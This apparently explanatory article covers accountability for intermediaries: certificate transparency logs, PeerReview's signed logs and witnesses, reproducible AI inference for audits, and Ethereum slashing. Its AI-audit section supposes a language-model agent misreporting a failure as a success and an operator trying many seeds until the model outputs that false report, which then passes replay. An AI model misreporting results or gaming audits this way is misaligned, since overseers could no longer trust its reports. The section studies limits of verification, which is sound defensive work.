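The log checks only that a certificate's chain leads to a root authority the log accepts, not that the certificate is correct. A site's owner can spot a false certificate because they know which certificates they requested, and can then ask the authority to revoke it or browser makers to block it.

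A public log would work less well for some kinds of trust report, because it would expose unfair criticism more readily than undeserved praise. A false certificate can harm the site it names, so the site's owner has a reason to look for one. But if B publishes a signed report that C's data are sound, when C invented a tenth of them, C benefits from the false report and is unlikely to object.

### Proving what a log contains

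A log may hold far more entries than a browser can download. It therefore arranges them in a *Merkle tree*, a structure of hashes that lets anyone check a single entry against one short value. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                       T
               /               \
          H1234                 H5678
         /     \               /     \
      H12       H34         H56       H78
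     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   H1    H2  H3    H4    H5    H6  H7    H8
```

H1 is the hash of entry 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up to the top hash, T. The log signs T together with the number of entries to produce a *signed tree head*. If the log changes any entry, every hash above that entry changes, including T.

Suppose A has a certificate that is supposed to be entry 6. The log sends an *inclusion proof* consisting of H5, H78 and H1234. A then does the following:

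1. A hashes the entry for its certificate and gets H6.
2. A hashes H5 and H6 together and gets H56.
3. A hashes H56 and H78 together and gets H5678.
4. A hashes H1234 and H5678 together and compares the result with the signed T.

If they match, the certificate is in the log, because faking a match would take two different inputs with the same hash. Laurie and colleagues also add different prefixes to entries and to pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The proof needs three hashes for eight entries and one more each time the log doubles, so 30 are enough for a billion entries.

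A *consistency proof* shows that the log has added entries without changing or removing old ones. Suppose the log had six entries when a monitor saved its top hash, which was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries and sends the monitor H1234, H56 and H78. The monitor hashes the first two together and gets the top hash it saved. It then hashes H56 with H78, hashes H1234 with the result, and gets the new top hash, T. Both calculations use the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries have not changed.

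The intruder at DigiNotar apparently edited its logs. If an intruder edits a log that publishes tree heads, anyone who kept an earlier tree head can detect the change by comparing that tree head with the altered log.

### Split views

These proofs do not stop a log from keeping two trees. Suppose a log colludes with an attacker who has a false certificate for a bank. The log shows A a tree with the false certificate as entry 6, and shows the bank's monitor a tree with a harmless entry 6. A receives a valid inclusion proof and the monitor receives valid consistency proofs, so neither notices the attack. This equivocation by the log is known as a *split-view attack*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't prevent it, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

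A and the monitor can detect the attack by comparing tree heads, a technique called *gossip*. They would find that the log had signed two different top hashes for a tree of eight entries, and they could show both to anyone as proof. If their tree heads cover different numbers of entries, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the log cannot provide. The log can't merge the two trees later, so to hide the attack it has to prevent A and the monitor from ever comparing tree heads.

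Gossip needs a connection the attacker does not control. It can also compromise privacy, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which site its user has visited. Laurie and colleagues describe gossip as an active area of research and do not specify how to do it.

Chrome makes the attack harder by requiring several logs. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, timestamps embedded in a certificate must come from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. The logs must have at least two operators between them, so an attacker needs the help of at least two operators to hide a false certificate. This is the f + 1 rule for signed messages with f = 1. A third timestamp does not necessarily raise f, because one operator may run two of the three logs. Counting operators instead of logs also addresses the Sybil problem,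 though Google has to decide which operators are separate.

Google also runs its own monitor, which checks whether logs include the certificates they should and whether their trees are consistent (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). But a log operator who plans a split view can show this monitor the harmless tree too.

Chrome stops requiring timestamps if it has not received an updated list of logs for 70 days. Otherwise, an outdated copy of Chrome could reject valid certificates because it did not recognise newer logs. This favours liveness over safety, and it leaves users who do not update their browsers less protected.

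### The Fina certificates

Public logs help only if somebody reads them. Cloudflare uses the address 1.1.1.1 for a service that translates site names into internet addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates and its secret key could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept.

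Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. Cloudflare replied that no authority should issue a certificate without checking who controls the address. Most of the other site names on the certificates were not registered.

Fina published the certificates in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first. By then, Fina had revoked nine of the twelve, the first within 33 minutes. The other three were still valid, including one it had issued in May.

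Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also did not filter alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them, and because there were so many, it had not turned them on for all its own domain names. Staff then misjudged two reports sent through the company's reporting programme, and responded only after a third appeared on a public mailing list.

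Cloudflare contacted Fina and Microsoft on 3 September. Microsoft, whose root store included Fina, began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default, so their users were not at risk unless they had changed the settings. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said that the secret keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

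Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require timestamps, so they would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them. Cloudflare promised better alerts and said it was working to extend the logging requirement to such programs.

Public logs were more reassuring in the eMudhra case. Six of the eight weak keys could sign website certificates, and Google found no such certificates in the logs before it blocked the keys, according to The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security*. Up-to-date copies of Chrome would have rejected an unlogged forgery, so it is unlikely that anyone used these keys to deceive people running those copies. The lack of log entries is much weaker evidence for software that does not require timestamps from the logs.

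### Changes to logs and browser policy in 2026

Since 15 June 2026, Google has required the authorities in Chrome's root store to log every precertificate before issuing the corresponding certificate. Previously it only recommended logging, within 24 hours. The rule can prevent careless omissions, but someone who has broken into an authority will ignore it.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, planned to shut down its logs of the original design by the end of February 2026 and use only a newer design (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Logs of the newer design must publish entries within one minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can stay hidden for up to twice the publication delay, which is at most two minutes for an honest log of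 the newer design.

Chrome at first required at least one timestamp from a log of the original design. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explained that the new logs ran relatively untested software, so several might have failed at once. Some monitors also could not read the new logs yet. By November 2025 most of these concerns had eased, and DeBlasio proposed dropping the requirement. Chrome's current policy does not include it.

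A larger change is due in 2027. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting authority keys based on P-256, a widely used signature method, on 15 March 2027. Signatures that can resist quantum computers are much larger, and sending several with every certificate would slow connections. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) therefore proposes *Merkle Tree Certificates*. An authority puts potentially millions of certificates in one tree and signs only the tree head. Each site then sends browsers an inclusion proof. Because this proof is part of the certificate, an authority can't issue the certificate without adding it to a public tree. Google plans to introduce these certificates in early 2027.

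An authority could still show different trees to different viewers. Chrome's test programme therefore requires at least two signatures on certificates that carry their own, one from the authority and one from a recognised *mirror*, a server that keeps a copy of the authority's log. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) adds that Google will check whether the mirrors show consistent trees and whether authorities have only added entries to them. The second signature adds little protection if one organisation controls both the authority and the mirror.

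Neither a log nor a mirror shows whether the authority checked who controls a site name before vouching for it. Google is exploring a system in which authorities would publish lasting proof of that check, which Fina could not have done for 1.1.1.1. Anyone could verify the proof, so A could examine the evidence behind B's statement instead of relying on B's word.

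## PeerReview: signed logs that expose a misbehaving node

A certificate authority makes only one kind of statement, so browser makers can specify in advance what evidence it should keep, but an intermediary like B may send many kinds of message. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way to hold a node to account for all of them, as long as its software always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Each node logs every message it sends or receives, and other nodes check the log by rerunning the node's software on the logged inputs.

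*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposed fault detection as a way to settle disputes in which two nodes accuse each other. The oral-message algorithm lets lieutenants agree on an order despite such a dispute, but they may never learn who lied. PeerReview can identify the liar, although it does not help nodes agree.

### Logs and witnesses

Each log entry has a sequence number s, a type t (such as SEND or RECEIVE) and some content c. The node also computes a hash for entry k:

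h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

Here H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data. Each hash depends on the one before, so the log forms a *hash chain*, and a change to an old entry changes every later hash. The node signs s_k and h_k to produce an *authenticator*, which commits the node to entry k and everything before it.

When C sends B a message, both of them commit to it:

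1. C logs the message as sent and attaches its authenticator for that entry.
2. B checks the authenticator against the message and discards the message if they do not match.
3. B logs the message as received, together with C's authenticator.
4. B returns an acknowledgement with its own authenticator for the new entry.

B cannot claim to have received something that C never sent, because B would need C's signature. C can also prove that B received the message.

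In PeerReview, each node keeps its own log, and a few other nodes, called its *witnesses*, audit it. A node that receives an authenticator from another node, B, forwards it to B's witnesses. At regular intervals, a witness asks B for its new log entries and checks that they form a single chain containing all those authenticators. The witness then loads a recent snapshot of B's state into a reference copy of B's software, runs the copy on the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged ones.

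### How witnesses catch a false report

Suppose B's software is supposed to pass C's status on to A. C reports a failure, but B tells A that C succeeded.

| Log | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| C's | 41 | Sent to B: "C failed" |
| B's | 7 | Received from C: "C failed", with C's authenticator for entry 41 |
| B's | 8 | Sent to A: "C succeeded" |
| A's | 23 | Received from B: "C succeeded", with B's authenticator for entry 8 |

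A forwards B's authenticator for entry 8 to B's witnesses. One of them obtains and replays B's log. Given entry 7 as input, the reference copy sends "C failed", which contradicts entry 8. The witness can now use the log segment and B's authenticator to prove that B deviated from its software. Anyone with the reference software can repeat the check.

B could try to tamper with entry 7:

- **Changing it to "C succeeded".** The entry must include a matching authenticator from C, and B cannot forge one.
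- **Deleting it.** C has B's signed acknowledgement of entry 7 and has forwarded it to the witnesses. A log without that entry does not match it.
- **Never acknowledging C's message.** C complains to B's witnesses. Entry 8 also fails the replay, because B's software would not report a success without having received one.

The same entries protect an honest B. If C had reported success and later denied it, C's authenticator in B's log would show that B passed on what it received.

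B might also keep two logs. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server has ten units of a resource and promises eight to one client and five to another. If it recorded each promise in a separate log, each log would pass a replay. But both clients forward their authenticators to the server's witnesses, which request a single chain that contains both. The server cannot produce one, so the witnesses can expose this form of equivocation too.

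### Proof and suspicion

PeerReview distinguishes wrong actions from silence. A node *exposes* another node, B, if it has proof that B's log is inconsistent or fails the replay. It *suspects* B if B has not acknowledged a message or has not handed over part of its log. Proof is permanent, but a slow network could also have caused the delay, so a suspicion ends as soon as B responds. Until then, correct nodes can refuse to deal with B.

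This leaves B some room to cheat. Suppose C reports success and then sends a correction. B can ignore the correction until A has paid, and then acknowledge it. The suspicion lapses, and nobody can prove that B received the correction earlier.

Haeberlen and colleagues call a node *detectably faulty* if it sends a message that its software could not have produced from its earlier inputs, or two messages that could not belong to the same log. The messages must also affect a correct node, directly or through other messages. A node that is not detectably faulty is *detectably ignorant* if it never acknowledges some message from a correct node. The paper proves four guarantees:

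- Every correct node eventually suspects a detectably ignorant node, and does so forever.
- If a node is detectably faulty, every correct node eventually exposes or forever suspects either that node or a faulty accomplice.
- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.
- No correct node suspects another correct node forever.

An accomplice is a node that passed on the effects of the fault. If C breaks the rules in a message to B, and B hides this from the witnesses, the witnesses may get evidence only against B. A then learns that B is faulty, but may never get proof against C.

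PeerReview can catch a single false message, whereas EigenTrust typically needs repeated misbehaviour before it lowers a node's score. PeerReview also prevents any group of liars, however large, from framing an honest node.

### What PeerReview assumes

These guarantees depend on six assumptions:

- Each node's software is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs.
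- A message from one correct node to another eventually arrives if the sender repeats it often enough.
- The hash function is secure.
- Each node has a signing key tied to a single identity. Otherwise an exposed node could return under a new name.
- Witnesses have a reference copy of the software of every node they audit.
- Every faulty node has at least one correct witness.

If at most f nodes are faulty, f witnesses per node are enough, because at most f − 1 other nodes can be faulty alongside a faulty node, so at least one of its witnesses is correct. If all of B's witnesses are faulty, B may escape detection, but there still can't be false proof against a correct node. *TNIC* (2025), which rebuilds PeerReview on trusted network cards, keeps this assumption about witnesses.

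Witnesses also have to see B's log, which may be awkward when B wants to hide its suppliers from its clients, especially if the clients are its witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend excluding from the audit any part of the software that handles sensitive information, but A needs the suppliers' reports to be audited.

### Costs in three applications

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a system for streaming video.

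In the file system, an empty request took 0.08 milliseconds without PeerReview and 1.6 milliseconds with it. The added delay came mostly from creating and checking signatures, and would hardly matter over the internet, where delays are much longer. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the requests of two others. Postponing audits to quiet periods restored almost full speed during short bursts.

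The researchers tested the email service by replaying a day of real traffic from 25 users. With five witnesses per node, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Each node's log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or about 125 gigabytes a year. In another test, three faulty nodes denied that a stored file existed, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer.

In the video system, clients pass the stream on to one another. Logs grew by 147 megabytes an hour, but 135 of those were video that nodes could soon delete. A client that refused to forward anything was exposed and cut off. One that forwarded video only when its witnesses challenged it ended up sending more data than if it had cooperated.

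Guaranteeing detection takes a lot of traffic in large networks. If a tenth of the nodes may be faulty, each node needs a tenth of all nodes as witnesses, and the traffic for checking consistency grows with the square of the number of witnesses. The PeerReview paper estimated that the email service could support about 130 nodes on home broadband connections of the time.

Accepting a tiny risk of missing a fault makes much larger networks possible. In a network of 10,000 nodes, each node would need 1,000 witnesses for certainty. With ten randomly chosen witnesses per node, the chance that all ten are faulty is one in ten billion, so the chance that this happens to any of the 10,000 nodes is about one in a million. Using fewer witnesses, together with random sampling in the consistency checks, let the email service scale to more than 10,000 nodes.

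### What an audit cannot catch

PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correct node. In the experiments, witnesses audited every ten seconds. If A pays B immediately after receiving a false report, the next audit may give A proof of the fraud but will not return the money. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that accountability alone is not enough when damage is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out. The threat of exposure may still deter B if B has something to lose, such as future business or a deposit.

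Replaying a node's log does not expose a false input from outside the system, because the replay uses the same input. The paper's example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, if B's employee types in a quality score of 0.87 without inspecting C's data, B's software passes on the score correctly and the witnesses find no fault. To catch this, they would need other evidence, such as an independent inspection of the data.

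Replay also tests only whether B followed its agreed software. If that software rounds C's scores up, the inflated scores pass replay. Haeberlen and colleagues compare this to obeying the letter of the law but not its spirit.

Colluding nodes can leave messages out of their logs. Suppose C tells B privately that the work failed, then sends B a signed message that says "C succeeded", which B passes on to A. If B and C both leave the private message out, their logs replay without error. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that faults which no correct node can observe have little practical relevance, because the faulty nodes behave towards everyone else as if they were correct. This is less reassuring for trust reports, because A still ends up with a bad data set even if every message it gets from B and C looks correct.

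### Why replaying an AI model is hard

If B is an AI agent, its software may not be deterministic. A language model writes its output in *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and usually picks each one at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. The random choices are easy to replay because PeerReview already saves the *seed*, the number from which a program generates them.

The greater difficulty is that the calculated probabilities can vary slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s together first. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang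 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of the differences between runs.

A small difference can change the rest of the output. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token in first place and made the text diverge from there. The paper also reports that changing the batch changed the model's tool call in 2 of 188 tool-use requests. PeerReview would count a mismatch like this as proof against an honest node, so without determinism its protection against false accusations also fails.

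### Making AI models reproducible

One remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this in September 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34 per cent.

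Newer methods control how the server groups requests and leave most of the arithmetic unchanged. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) achieved 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than methods that fix the order of additions. Qi and colleagues protect only the requests that need to be reproducible, and one version of their method adds 0.5 to 0.8 per cent to the response time of ordinary batching. Both require the replay to use the same hardware and software as the original run.

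A witness can save time by feeding the model a finished answer all at once instead of generating it again token by token, but the two procedures may not give identical results, even in a mode labelled "deterministic". *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared them and found that only 3 of 384 comparisons matched exactly in one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode. The paper's own program, which comes with a formal proof of determinism, passed all 5,488 of the paper's tests, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program.

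Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, left the software unchanged and recorded the conditions of each run instead. Repeated runs matched exactly if they used the same type of GPU, model weights, software versions, division of work between GPUs, and batch size at each step. Some compressed models were exceptions because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia GPU on ordinary processors, so a witness does not need the same GPU. The program does not yet support the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use.

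Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 randomly chosen responses a day would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting an operator who falsifies one in a thousand. This would take at least 30 server processors. But a random check would probably miss a single false report among millions of honest ones, so A would have to ask for an audit of the report it cares about.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers with fully specified rules for rounding and overflow. Its software produces the same output on different processors and GPUs.

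*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent of PeerReview for language models, a system from the company Eigen Labs. An operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and the request specifies the model, software, GPU type and seed. If someone disputes the output, a committee reruns the request inside secure hardware that keeps the data private, and compares the results byte by byte. All 10,000 test runs on one type of GPU matched, but outputs from two different types never did. The modified arithmetic ran at 95 to 98 per cent of normal speed. The verdict also depends on at least two thirds of the committee, weighted by their financial deposits, being honest, whereas in PeerReview a single correct witness can produce proof that others can check.

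### When exact replay is impossible

Where exact replay is not possible, a verifier can still look for statistical evidence. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reran models with the same seed and found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched despite small rounding differences. The method could reliably detect within 300 tokens whether an operator had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. But it cannot prove that a short message like "C succeeded" is false, because the message contains only a few tokens.

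Many companies also keep their models' weights secret, so witnesses have no reference copy to run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let an operator prove that it ran the promised model without revealing the weights. Proving one response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time. With the default settings, an operator can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation and could still miss a change from "failed" to "succeeded" in a long report.

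### An accurate replay of a wrong answer

Even a perfect replay shows only that a certain model produced a certain output. Suppose B is a language model that reads "C failed" and writes "C succeeded". The replay produces the same mistake, so the witnesses find no fault. *AUDITA* (2026) points out that language-model agents have no reference implementation, and that even replaying a full execution cannot detect a fault when a machine faithfully runs flawed software.

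B's operator could also exploit the model's randomness. If the model makes this mistake once in a hundred runs, an operator who tries 300 seeds has a 95 per cent chance of getting the false report. The operator can then send A that report with the seed that produced it, and the replay will match. To prevent this, A should choose the seed, or B should commit to it before seeing C's message.

B's log is still useful to A in both cases, because it contains C's signed "C failed" next to B's "C succeeded". Haeberlen and colleagues note that auditors can check such records against a written specification instead of replaying the software. For one-line messages, a rule that B must repeat the last status C signed would be enough. If B condenses a 40-page analysis into a paragraph, A has to trust somebody to judge whether the summary is fair.

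## Ethereum: penalties for validators that sign contradictory votes

PeerReview can prove that B broke the rules, but the proof does B little harm unless B has something to lose. Ethereum is a network of computers that jointly keep a public ledger and run programs on it. Its *validators* propose and vote on *blocks*, the batches of transactions that make up the ledger. Each validator must first deposit some ether, the network's currency, and loses some or all of that deposit if it signs contradictory votes. This penalty is called *slashing*.

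A seller, A, is waiting to ship goods to C until the validators' votes show that C's payment stands, so the validators are the intermediary. If they showed A a ledger in which C has paid and showed everyone else one in which C still has the money, A would ship the goods without being paid.

### Why signatures do not lift the one-third limit

Signed messages let honest generals agree despite any number of traitors, but only if everyone knows how long to wait for a message, which nobody knows on the internet. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied networks where a limit on delays exists but is unknown, or holds only from some unknown moment on. They proved that agreement in such networks requires that fewer than a third of the nodes be faulty, even with signatures.

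Divide the nodes into three groups, P, Q and R, each with at most f members, so that any one group might be entirely faulty. The nodes must decide whether C has paid. If all of them are honest and start with the same answer, they must choose that answer. Consider three situations:

- **R is silent.** P and Q start with "paid". R may have crashed, so they cannot wait for it forever. R may also be honest but slow and hold the same answer, so they have to decide "paid".
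- **P is silent.** Q and R start with "unpaid" and, by the same reasoning, decide "unpaid".
- **Q is faulty, and messages between P and R are slow.** P starts with "paid" and R with "unpaid". Q behaves towards P as in the first situation and towards R as in the second. P decides "paid" and R decides "unpaid" before either hears from the other.

Q forges nothing in the third situation. It signs contradictory messages with its own keys, and P and R cannot compare them in time.

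Dwork and colleagues also gave protocols that work with 3f + 1 nodes. As long as at most f nodes are faulty, these protocols guarantee safety, meaning that honest nodes never disagree, however late messages arrive. Liveness depends on the network, because honest nodes may have to wait until delays settle down before they can decide.

### Quorums that overlap

Since f nodes may never answer, a node can wait for at most n − f votes. With n = 3f + 1, that makes a quorum of 2f + 1. Two quorums have 4f + 2 places between them, but there are only 3f + 1 nodes to fill them, so some nodes must belong to both:

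(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

| Nodes (n) | Possible faults (f) | Quorum | Nodes in both quorums, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 |

At most f nodes are faulty, so at least one node in the overlap between two quorums is honest. An honest node votes for only one value in a round, so two conflicting values cannot both get a quorum. With three nodes and one possible fault, a quorum would be two, and two quorums might share only the faulty node.

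In 1999 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov used this arithmetic to build Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a protocol fast enough for everyday use. Their test file system ran only 3 per cent slower than a standard one. Most earlier designs were either too slow or became unsafe if an attacker delayed honest nodes' messages.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, describe a simplified version of PBFT:

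1. A leader proposes a value.
2. Each node votes for the first valid proposal it receives, and 2f + 1 votes form a certificate.
3. A node that sees the certificate *locks* on the value and votes again.
4. Once 2f + 1 nodes have cast this second vote, the value is final.

If the leader stalls, another node takes over and collects reports from 2f + 1 nodes on what they have locked on. The new leader can propose a different value only if these reports show that the nodes are free to accept it. When a value is final, at least f + 1 honest nodes have locked on it, and any group of 2f + 1 nodes includes at least one of them. That node's report prevents the new leader from overturning the decision.

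The limit f covers every kind of fault, so if all the nodes run the same program, one bug can make more than f of them faulty at once. The usual remedy is to write several independent versions of the program, but the blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) warns that this is difficult and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes.

### A third of the deposits

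If more than f nodes are faulty, two conflicting values can both get a quorum. The two quorums still share at least f + 1 nodes, and each of those nodes has signed both values. Ethereum uses these signatures as evidence, under a design for making blocks final proposed in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017).

Casper weights votes by deposit instead of counting validators, so an attacker gains no voting power by splitting one deposit among a thousand Sybil identities.

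In the original design, every hundredth block is a *checkpoint*, and a checkpoint's height is its place in the sequence of checkpoints. A vote names two checkpoints on the same branch, an earlier *source* and a later *target*. When validators with at least two thirds of all deposits vote for the same source and target, they create a *link* between the two checkpoints. A checkpoint is *justified* if a chain of links leads to it from the first block. A justified checkpoint becomes *final* when a link joins it to the next checkpoint.

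A validator loses its deposit if it signs either of the following:

- **Two different votes for the same target height.**
- **Two votes of which one surrounds the other**, with an earlier source and a later target.

To see why these two rules are enough, suppose that checkpoint X at height 5 is final. Validators with two thirds of the deposits have then voted for a link from X to the next checkpoint, at height 6. Suppose that Y, on a different branch and at height 5 or above, is final too. A chain of links leads from the first block to Y, and it contains neither X nor the checkpoint after X. There are two possibilities:

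- **The chain has a checkpoint at height 5 or 6.** Two different checkpoints at that height are then justified, each with two thirds of the deposits behind it. Validators with at least a third of the deposits (2/3 + 2/3 − 1) voted for both and broke the first rule.
- **The chain jumps over both heights.** One of its links then starts at height 4 or lower and ends at height 7 or higher. A vote for that link surrounds a vote for the link from 5 to 6. Validators with at least a third of the deposits signed both and broke the second rule.

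The same argument works at any height, so two conflicting checkpoints can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits provably broke a rule. Buterin and Griffith call this property *accountable safety*. According to *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), other researchers have since checked it with Coq, a program for verifying proofs.

The evidence is much simpler than in PeerReview. Two signed votes are enough to prove the fault, so nobody needs a log, a witness or a reference copy of the validator's software. Anyone can submit the votes to the ledger in a transaction and collect a small fee.

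Accountable safety makes it expensive to cause a loss like A's, but does not protect A from it. Validators had deposited about 38.6 million ether in spring 2026, according to CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*. A third of that is about 12.9 million ether, or roughly 34 billion dollars at the price in Protos' October 2026 report *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*. The network destroys the ether it takes from validators, so A gets no compensation.

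The penalty also no longer deters validators that have left and withdrawn their deposits, since they can sign a conflicting version of old history without losing money. The 2017 design therefore holds deposits for about four months after a validator leaves. It also relies on users to check the ledger every month or two and to refuse any later change to blocks they have seen become final.

### Similar protocols, different evidence

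Whether anyone can identify the faulty nodes that caused a disagreement depends on details that make no difference while the protocol works. Sheng and colleagues calculated how many of these nodes an investigator can prove guilty, and how many honest nodes' records the proof requires.

Suppose PBFT runs on four nodes, of which 1 and 2 are honest and X and Y are faulty. X and Y vote with node 1 for "paid", and node 1 accepts this as final. Messages to node 2 are delayed, so it doesn't receive the decision. When a new leader takes over, X and Y falsely report that they never locked on "paid". Together with node 2's truthful report, this gives the leader the three reports it needs to propose "unpaid", which node 2 accepts as final.

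If every message is signed, the investigator compares the three final votes for "paid" with the three reports to the new leader. Only X and Y signed both a vote and a report, and their reports contradict their votes.

For speed, however, Castro and Liskov's protocol normally used *message authentication codes* instead of signatures. The sender computes the code with a secret key it shares with the recipient. The recipient can check the code but could also have produced it, so the code cannot prove to anyone else that the sender wrote the message. An investigator therefore cannot prove any node guilty, even with the records of every honest node.

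HotStuff, a later protocol, requires fewer messages because a new leader shows the nodes only the most recent certificate it has received, instead of everyone's reports. A node may abandon its lock if that certificate is newer than the lock. A faulty node can therefore claim that it changed its vote because the leader showed it a newer certificate. Whether an investigator can disprove this depends on what information each vote includes about the certificate.

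| Protocol | Honest nodes whose records are needed | Provable culprits |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 1 | f + 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | Even all are not enough | 0 |
| HotStuff, vote gives the certificate's round number | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, vote gives the certificate's hash | f + 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, vote gives neither | All | 1 |

All five are equally safe with up to f faulty nodes, so a designer who tests only for agreement would not notice the difference. Where the table shows f + 1 culprits, the result holds for up to 2f faulty nodes.

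Sheng and colleagues also proved that protocols for 2f + 1 nodes with a known limit on message delays can expose at most one culprit, because two majorities of f + 1 nodes may share only one member. A group that relies on timely messages so that it can use fewer nodes therefore loses most of its evidence about who was at fault.

### Slashing in practice

Ethereum's actual penalties depend on how many validators offend at about the same time. eth2book's *Part 2*, from an online guide by Benjamin Edgington, explains the rules in force from 2022. An offender immediately lost a thirty-second of its deposit, at most 1 ether, and had to leave. Eighteen days later it faced a second penalty:

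min(D, 3SD / T)

Here D is the validator's deposit, S is the total of all deposits slashed within 18 days before or after, and T is the total of all active deposits. For a validator with 32 ether, this penalty is almost nothing if few others offend, 9.6 ether if a tenth of all deposits are involved, and the full 32 if a third are. The penalty is therefore small for isolated mistakes but takes the attackers' entire deposits if an attack is large enough to finalise conflicting checkpoints.

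As of 2026, Rated's *Slashings* had recorded 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents, the largest of which involved 77. More than 900,000 validators were active that spring. The companies Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr accounted for 257 of the 573, and individuals who run their own validators accounted for 227.

One of the larger incidents, on 10 September 2025, involved 39 validators according to AMBCrypto, or 40 according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, which linked most of them to Ankr. Each lost about 0.3 ether, then worth about 1,300 dollars. AMBCrypto blamed the operators and said some validators had signed twice because of duplicate set-ups during a migration. Rated now gives the slashing penalty as 0.1 ether.

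As far as Edgington could determine, all but one of the slashings happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to keep a validator online if one machine failed. A backup like this can lead the validator to sign contradictory votes, which the rules punish. In eth2book, he argues that the initial penalty has only hurt small operators who made mistakes, and that Ethereum should abolish it.

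No incident has involved close to a third of all deposits. Past incidents show that Ethereum reliably catches careless operators, but they are weak evidence about how well the penalties would deter a well-funded attacker.

The exception was a deliberate attack in April 2023. Validators often sell the space in their blocks to specialised builders, who compete to assemble the most valuable block. The sale goes through a relay, which reveals a block's contents only after the validator has signed its header, so that the validator cannot steal the trades. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) describes how one validator signed a header with two fields set to zero. The relay did not check these fields. When it tried to publish the block, other nodes rejected it as invalid, but the relay still revealed the contents to the validator. The validator then signed a second block with the trades rearranged to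 its own advantage.

*Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023) classes this as equivocation. The victims, automated trading programs, lost about $25 million, while the validator's penalty was about 1 ether, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026). On 16 November 2026, a US judge acquitted the two brothers who ran the validator because prosecutors had not proved that they made a material false statement. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that the judge did not rule on whether their conduct was right.

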